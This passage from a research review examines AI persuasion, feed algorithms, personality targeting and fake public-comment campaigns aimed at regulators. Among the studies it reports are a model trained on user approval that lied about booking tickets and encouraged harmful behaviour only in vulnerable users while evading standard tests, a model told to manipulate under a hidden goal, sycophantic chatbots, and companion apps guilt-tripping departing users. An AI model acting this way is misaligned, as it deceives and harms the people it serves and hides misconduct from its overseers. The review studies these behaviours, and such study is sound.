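| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

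The maker of an AI research tool for judges could choose which precedents appear first. In this experiment, position alone had little effect, but what the chatbot wrote about the options had a large effect. That effect was about 20 points smaller when the chatbot tried to hide what it was doing. The experiment is weaker evidence about choices that matter to people, because roughly two-thirds of participants in every group took a dollar instead of the book when Salvi and colleagues offered it.

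### AI against debaters and canvassers

A company that already employs good lawyers and lobbyists gains little from using AI to persuade the public unless AI persuades better than they do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, including four world champions, also voted on which issues to use and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

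| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was within the margin of error.

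AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length. The difference in persuasive effect was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Without the limits, the AI sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

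Courts already impose limits like these. Lawyers have weeks to write a brief, the rules cap its length, and each side gets a fixed time at a hearing. The experiment made things harder for people than a court would, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Even without an advantage in speed, an AI might save a company money or help a litigant who can't afford a good lawyer. An AI would have a greater advantage in a long exchange of messages with an official, where nobody limits how much it writes.

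AI's lead was fairly consistent across different kinds of people. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 groups by age, politics, personality and other traits, and AI was significantly ahead in 45 of them. It did not need to predict who would respond to what. The lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), and most officials know their subject far better than a typical volunteer.

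In the last of these experiments, AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and AI by 21.3p, over three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anything from 1.5p to 11.6p, but AI's lead of 14.7p is well outside the margin of error. The canvassers worked by text, so they couldn't use their voice and presence as they could in person.

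### Manipulative tactics and developers' thresholds

A chatbot that wins by making more claims may be persuading people rationally if the claims are true. In the trial with debaters, however, how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Akbulut and colleagues looked for other kinds of manipulation in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one option. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and told the other only to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

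The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it did not. More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of four measures, but neither did significantly better than the other. Instructions to manipulate did help on some measures in other topics, strengthening more people's existing views about investments and reversing more people's views about supplements.

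People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned opponents or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test on British volunteers is weak evidence of how officials elsewhere would respond.

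Google DeepMind used this method to test Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 it had added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and chose to address the risk through its rules for models and users. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach.

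Thresholds of this kind suit mass persuasion better than the corruption of one institution. If a model helped a company mislead three commissioners about a single licence, the commission would have lost its independence even if there were no measurable large-scale harm. Counting manipulative replies would catch more of these attempts, but the experiments suggest that the count is a poor predictor of whether an attempt will succeed.

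### How long the effects last

In the trial of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 participants from the trials with debaters and canvassers for their opinions, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

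A litigant needs a judge to stay persuaded only until the ruling, which stays in force even if the judge later has doubts. If the ruling comes soon after the last brief, the fading of persuasion over time offers little protection. A company that wants a regulator to be lenient for years would need to keep renewing the effect. Regulated companies do talk to the same officials repeatedly, but none of these trials tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

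### Paid listeners with little at stake

The researchers paid nearly everyone in these trials to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many members of the public would choose to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, so the results are a poor guide to how much chatbots would persuade voters in an election campaign. This objection is weaker for courts and regulators, because officials read the parties' submissions as part of their job.

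Other differences make officials harder to persuade. Participants lost nothing by changing a rating and risked very little by signing a petition or giving away a few pence. They were also members of the public, often with only a mild opinion on the subject. Someone who has ruled on similar questions for 20 years has a more settled view, and these trials did not measure how much smaller the effect on such a person would be.

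In most of the trials, nobody argued the other side. The debates with GPT-4 were a partial exception, since participants had to argue against their opponent themselves. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, they tended to finish more convinced of the side they had defended. This may be partly because defending a position makes people believe it more, which would not apply to a judge listening to two lawyers. The result still suggests that an AI's arguments are much less persuasive when someone answers them.

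### Warnings as a defence

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that had a hidden, harmful goal. Some used DISARM, a program that labelled manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, explained how they worked and what hidden purpose they might serve, and kept a running summary of them. These users' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who did not use DISARM.

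Simpler warnings have done much less. In the shopping experiment, the share who chose a sponsored book was 55.5% with a general warning and "Sponsored" labels and 61.2% without them, a difference within the margin of error. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the adverts and tailored them to personality, and this made no significant difference either.

A "Sponsored" label shows shoppers who benefits but gives them no reason to think the book is bad. DISARM pointed to particular words and explained the trick. The people it warned also had more reason to resist, because the chatbot was trying to harm them. Because the experiments differ in both respects, we can't tell which mattered more. The form of the warning also affects whether people read it. In early interviews, Smith and colleagues found that users noticed short tags under the chatbot's messages but rarely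 opened a detailed panel at the side.

In court, the opposing lawyer gives a warning much like DISARM's, pointing to a passage in a brief and explaining why it misleads. No one does this when a company meets privately with a regulator, or when a judge consults an AI research tool. Software could give the warnings instead, but it would have to recognise slanted advice without making officials distrust good advice. Smith and colleagues tested their warnings only on a manipulative chatbot, so it is still unknown how much harm false alarms would do.

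## Observation of systems that predict and steer the public

Social networks, advertisers and chatbot makers predict the public's behaviour and act on those predictions every day. Where researchers could measure how feeds affect political attitudes, they found no detectable effect on Facebook and Instagram and small shifts on X. The evidence that adverts work better when they match the viewer's personality is weaker than its reputation suggests. Chatbots trained on their users' approval can learn to flatter them, and in simulations they learned to manipulate only the users who would reward manipulation.

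### Experiments on social media feeds

A feed algorithm decides which posts to show first by predicting what the user will do with each one. In code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2023, the basic calculation was

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

The formula for scoring posts gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. A 2% chance of a reply therefore added 0.27 to a post's score, more than the 0.20 added by a 40% chance of a like. The formula favoured posts that provoked people into replying, regardless of what they wrote.

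Researchers can test a feed's influence by changing it for a random group of users. During the 2020 US election, academics did this with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithm's selection with a feed that showed the newest posts first. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but made it show fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

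Two later teams studied X without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that sent each participant's feed to a language model. The model marked political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. The extension then moved those posts down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, added more of them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithm or its chronological feed.

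| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: newest posts first | about 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook: a third fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| X: hostile posts moved down | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
| X: hostile posts added | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
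| X: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| X: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |

The warmth scale runs from 0 to 100. Both of Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, with the margin of error around each extending from almost zero to more than four points. They calculate that feelings between American partisans took about three years to cool by the estimated amount. Roughly three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

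### Why the results differ

The Facebook and X results differ less than they appear to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects on Facebook of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but they would not have detected a slightly smaller one. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on X. The studies also measured different attitudes. Switching on X's algorithm changed people's views of current issues but had no detectable effect on their party loyalty or their hostility to the other party, which were among the attitudes Meta's experiments measured.

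Turning an algorithm off may also not undo its earlier effects. On X, people who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. They would still follow those accounts after turning the algorithm off. This could explain why Meta's users, whose feeds had been algorithmic for years, did not change their views when the algorithm stopped. But only a quarter of the X users had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who deliberately choose it may react differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for personality.

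The amount of politics in the feed also matters. Political posts made up about 7% of a typical Facebook user's feed, but an average of 32% for participants in the re-ranking experiment, which excluded people who saw little politics. That experiment also targeted the suspected cause directly by moving hostile posts. Switching Facebook feeds to chronological order reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have offset each other.

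X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the share of liberal posts only from 32% to 33%. This may not be steering as defined earlier, because the experiment does not show that anyone chose the direction. Earlier research found a similar tilt in 2016, when the platform had different owners. The re-ranking experiment is better evidence that someone could choose a direction. It required a language model to read the posts and, at most, knowledge of which party each user favoured.

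### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known field test of psychological targeting is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran Facebook campaigns aimed at people who had liked pages that extraverts or introverts tend to like. In the largest campaign, a beauty retailer's adverts reached 3.1 million women. Adverts matched to the audience's personality produced about 50% more purchases than mismatched ones.

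The campaign led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women reached. If a mismatched advert sells to 10 people in 100,000, a matched one would sell to 15, an increase of 0.005 percentage points. That increase could still be profitable for a retailer with millions of potential customers.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's delivery system predicts which people in an advertiser's chosen audience are likely to respond to each advert and shows it to them more often, rather than to a random sample. Suppose half of an audience are keen shoppers, who make 3 purchases per 10,000 viewers, and the other half make 1. If the system shows one advert to a group that is 75% keen shoppers, and an equally good advert to a group that is 50% keen shoppers, the first will lead to 2.5 purchases per 10,000 viewers and the second to 2.0. The first advert will look 25% better only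 because a larger share of its viewers were keen shoppers.

Matz's team replied that the delivery system was highly unlikely to explain their results. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Facebook controls the delivery system and holds the records of how it chose viewers. If the objection is right, prediction still helped the retailer, but by finding likely buyers rather than by changing anyone's mind.

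### What investigators found about Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made personality targeting notorious. It acquired data on up to 87 million Facebook users, which Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected through a quiz app. Its executives advertised that it could profile the personality of every American adult.

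The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, seized Cambridge Analytica's computers and reported its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. It found mainly well-known methods and widely available software. In internal messages, staff doubted the accuracy of the models and worried that the firm's publicity exaggerated what it could do. The regulator also found that the firm had no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party. Brad Parscale, who ran the Trump campaign's digital advertising, said in 2017 that the campaign had not used the firm's personality profiles because he did not think they worked, though a campaign has reason to play down a contractor's role.

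The investigation found a serious breach of privacy but could not determine how many votes the firm changed. That would have required a randomly chosen group of voters who did not receive the firm's messages. The case is therefore weak evidence for or against the effectiveness of targeting. The claim that targeting swung elections comes mainly from a company that was selling it.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

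Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free and train their models to earn more approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model could learn from such training, using other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated its replies, and training then made well-rated replies more likely.

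The researchers began with a small Meta model that already had safety training and almost never behaved badly. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. For example, when its booking tool failed, a booking assistant told users that it had bought their tickets. The users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it.

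In a more realistic version, people discussed their problems with a chatbot therapist, and only 2% of them approved of replies that encouraged things like drug use or violence. Each conversation came with a few details about the user, which implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else sound advice. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned the most approval. It learned to do the same when the details distinguished the groups without describing anyone as gullible.

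The model both predicts and steers, because it uses clues about a person to choose the reply that person will reward. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what training on approval can teach a model but doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the model that targeted the 2% scored the same as before training. Checking real conversations can miss it too. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

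The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with a second model helped in some settings. With this filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

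### Flattery and goodbyes in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, which probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The flattery was widespread enough for the company to notice quickly, but the problem might have lasted much longer if the model had flattered only 2% of users.

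Milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the models read posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, they still took the writer's side 51% of the time. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to a more critical one. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more.

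A judge who asks such an assistant to check a draft ruling might get the same kind of reassurance. The judge would then be less likely to catch a mistake, even though nobody outside the court would be choosing the result. However, Cheng and colleagues studied personal disputes, and a model may have more grounds to disagree with legal reasoning.

Serious cases seem to be rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them work. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of giving the user a distorted picture of reality. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, so training an assistant on those ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers also found about 50 cases in which people sent messages, often to partners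 or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user of six such apps and say goodbye 200 times on each. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 37% of the goodbyes on average, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, never did.

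In a follow-up experiment with 1,161 real people, users stayed for an average of 16 more seconds when the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, and 98 seconds when it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. This steering needed no personal data and only one prediction, that the user was about to leave. It didn't make the conversation more enjoyable, and the most effective message worked by making people curious. The study doesn't show how the apps came to behave this way, so it isn't evidence that training on approval was the cause.

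### What outsiders can observe

Studies of systems in use involve real stakes and enormous audiences, but the companies hold most of the data. In the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off, Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to trust participants to report which feed they had used, and only 599 of the 4,965 recorded their feeds at the end. Meta's cooperation gave researchers much better records, and the academics controlled the analysis and could publish without Meta's approval. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, so the experiments did not compare the chronological feed with the algorithm Meta normally used.

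Without random assignment, researchers struggle to tell a system's effect from a change in its users. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations Claude's users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the models had changed, people had become more open about their troubles, or different people had begun leaving ratings. They also saw each conversation separately, so they seldom knew what the user did next.

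Randomised experiments can miss some of a platform's influence too. The feed experiments lasted between a week and three months, while many people use these platforms for years. They also changed only the treated participants' feeds. If an algorithm leads politicians to write angrier posts and newspapers to report on them, this affects both the treated and control groups, so comparing them will not reveal it. A measured effect therefore doesn't show the most that a platform could do, which is what performative power describes.

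The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to share data with approved researchers. This access should make suspicious patterns easier to find, but it does not let researchers change the algorithm for a random group of users.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, if they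 cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

A therapy chatbot that encouraged a dependent user to take drugs could meet these conditions. A companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute probably would not, and neither would a feed that slightly shifts millions of people's opinions. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the 2021 draft, arguing that harm can build up without any single event being severe enough to count. The final text partly addresses this criticism. Its preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time, at least where a system exploits vulnerable people, and does not require that a company intend the harm. But it also states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative.

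The ban could in principle protect a court, because the harm may fall on someone other than the person manipulated. If an AI system deceived a judge and a litigant lost their home as a result, the litigant's loss would count. Harm to the court's independence is harder to fit into the test. If a research tool slightly biased thousands of minor rulings, each losing party might suffer little, and nobody could easily prove that a particular ruling would have been different without the tool.

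### Small effects on institutions that answer to the public

A shift of two points in public feeling gives a judge with life tenure little reason to rule differently. However, most American states elect at least some of their judges, and very few voters can decide a close election. If one candidate leads by 504,000 votes to 496,000, the result changes when 4,001 of the leader's voters switch, which is 0.4% of those who voted. The feed experiments don't show that ranking would change that many votes. People can feel warmer towards a party without voting for it, and switching on X's algorithm left party loyalty unchanged.

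Public opinion can also affect institutions without changing an election result. Among X users who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The experiment did not change any court's decision, but when more voters call an investigation illegitimate, lawmakers have more reason to cut an agency's budget or narrow its powers, and a president can more easily appoint people who will drop such cases.

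A platform under investigation can rank its users' feeds, unlike an ordinary litigant, who would have to buy adverts or try to profile the politicians. The platform would need only to show users slightly more criticism of the regulator. None of these experiments found a platform doing so, but they suggest that most users would not notice if one did, and that an outside researcher would need a large randomised trial to detect it.

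## Experiments and cases involving regulators and legislators

Companies have used predictions to hide from regulators, and marketing firms have sent regulators millions of comments in the names of people who never wrote them. In the best-documented cases, the predictions were about which app users were inspectors or which residents would sign a letter, and they did not help change an official's mind. Experiments show that messages can change what elected officials decide, but the messages that did so came from people.

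### How regulators lose independence without AI

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule transfers $10 million a year to one company from 10 million customers, who lose $1 each. The company can profitably spend millions defending the rule, but for a customer, saving $1 isn't worth an afternoon of opposing it. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

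Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) covers ways of influencing officials, including bribes, threats, control of information and the prospect of a job in the industry. The effect of that prospect is ambiguous even in theory, because an official who hopes to be hired may go easy on companies or may be strict to show expertise that companies will want to hire.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say that proving capture requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A decision that pleases an industry is not enough. Anyone alleging capture therefore needs a defensible account of what the public interest required, which is often disputed.

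Forecasts could make several parts of a lobbyist's work cheaper. A model trained on votes and speeches might help a lobbyist identify which commissioner is still undecided, in which weeks staff are most open to a new argument, or which studies to submit to a particular official. A model of past enforcement might show which breaches inspectors tend to miss.

However, *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and political intelligence, rather than trying to change minds. It takes little skill to predict who those allies are. Personal ties also matter, so a company that could predict an official's behaviour very well would still need someone with access to that official. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had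 once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when the senator left office.

### Predicting who the inspectors are

Uber used predictions directly against regulators. In *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), Mike Isaac of The New York Times revealed Greyball, a program the company used in cities that banned or restricted its service. Officers in these cities ordered rides to catch drivers, and Uber tried to identify their accounts. Its staff looked for people who kept opening and closing the app near government offices, for payment cards linked to police credit unions, and for the cheap phones that officers bought to set up many accounts. Users tagged as suspected officers saw a false version of the app, with imaginary cars or none. If a driver picked one of them up anyway, Uber sometimes phoned the driver and told them to end the trip.

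Portland, Oregon, investigated after Isaac's article appeared. Its transportation bureau reported that Uber had tagged 17 accounts there in December 2014, that 16 of them belonged to government officials, and that officers had requested rides 29 times without getting one. Uber's tagging therefore had a precision of about 94%, but its recall is unknown because the figures leave out any officers Uber failed to spot.

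Uber did not need an advanced model to do this. Officers had to behave differently from ordinary riders to do their job, and Uber could tolerate mistakes because wrongly tagging someone lost it only a few fares.

Greyball made evidence harder to collect, but Portland still enforced its rules. The city sued within days of Uber's arrival, and Uber agreed to suspend its service before the end of the month. It returned in April 2015, after the city decided to allow ride-hailing. In March 2017, days after Isaac's article, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, but no charges over the program became public.

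Volkswagen had already evaded regulators on a much larger scale. Software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven on roads. Regulators can protect themselves in a similar way elsewhere by gathering evidence without the company recognising them, for example with ordinary phones and private payment cards, or by demanding the company's own records.

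### Fake comments on net neutrality

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make or repeal a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging extra for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

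An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. The industry had hired marketing firms to sign up consumers who supported repeal, but some firms invented the support. Two of them each made up responses for 1.5 million people, The Independent reported. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more paid $615,000 in settlements.

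About as many fake comments supported net neutrality as opposed it. Roughly 9.3 million were in support, and one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million of those, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

The fake comments probably didn't change the decision. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, had proposed the repeal before most of them arrived, and said that the substance of comments mattered more than their number. The commissioners approved the repeal by three votes to two along party lines, and a federal appeals court upheld most of it in 2019. Agencies have to answer significant arguments in the comments, and courts can check whether they did. But agencies don't have to follow the majority of commenters, so submitting the same argument a million times should give it no extra legal weight.

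The fraud was also easy to detect, because only 6% of the comments were unique. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier warned in 2021 that AI would remove this weakness by writing believable comments in bulk. Suppose an agency receives 500 comments from individuals and 5,000 copies of a form letter. Software that groups identical texts reduces these to 501 items. If a language model has rewritten the letter 5,000 times, the same software leaves 5,500 items, and only one in eleven is from an individual.

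### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject rules that its staff had prepared over nearly two years. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district's board had received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

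The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm that also represents the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but this doesn't prove that the gas company paid.

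AI's role in the campaign is also disputed. The Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, calls the comments AI-generated in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) and announces that 22 state and local officials have asked for an investigation. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI to write the messages.

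The campaign seems to have involved predicting how residents, rather than board members, would behave. Klink said that CiviClick "knew the local targets who would respond". Clevinger described contacting more than half a million people from the company's database. If every email was genuine and nobody sent more than one, about 4% of those people wrote to the board.

Nobody knows how many of the emails were genuine. The district's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical of all the senders, a sample that small is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised.

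Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so a modest influence could have been enough. But the board was under other pressure too. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court against any ban or penalty on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and opponents had wrongly described them as a ban, as Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) points out.

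The case that the board was captured is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The board went against the advice of its staff, who had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths, and allies of the industry had campaigned for the board's decision. But evidence is missing on who paid for the emails and whether any member would have voted differently without them. Requiring each member to publish reasons would have helped with the second question, since a member who cited strong local opposition would have had to say where the evidence for it came from.

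### Similar campaigns in the Bay Area and New Mexico

*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the Bay Area's air regulator at least 85 letters opposing a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the letters. Ten of the people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent one. In spring 2026, the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but the council did not say what the money was for. Takemura's account dates the letters to 2025, so the donation doesn't show that Chevron paid for them.

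The largest recent case may not have involved AI. Residents of New Mexico complained that letters supporting Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, had appeared under their names after canvassers approached them. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments on the project's air quality permit. Bowling (2026) reports the results in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*.

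About 60% of the comments were copies of one letter supporting the permit, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses, and most gave phone numbers from outside the state. Another 4,700, mostly against the permit, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations, and several of the officials said they had not authorised them. Torrez stressed that these patterns did not establish who was responsible or what anyone had intended. A library or campaign office could send many honest comments from one address.

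Torrez asked the state's environment department to set the suspect comments aside and to consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them. The department had not yet ruled on the permit, so this check, unlike the one in Southern California, could still affect the decision. The department had already changed its comment website in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

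### Rules about who may comment

In September 2026, California passed a law that forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). An older state law on bots covers attempts to influence a purchase or an election, but not comments to a regulator. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the new law requires comments at local meetings to come from real people. People may still use AI to help them write, provided they don't comment far more often than a person ordinarily would.

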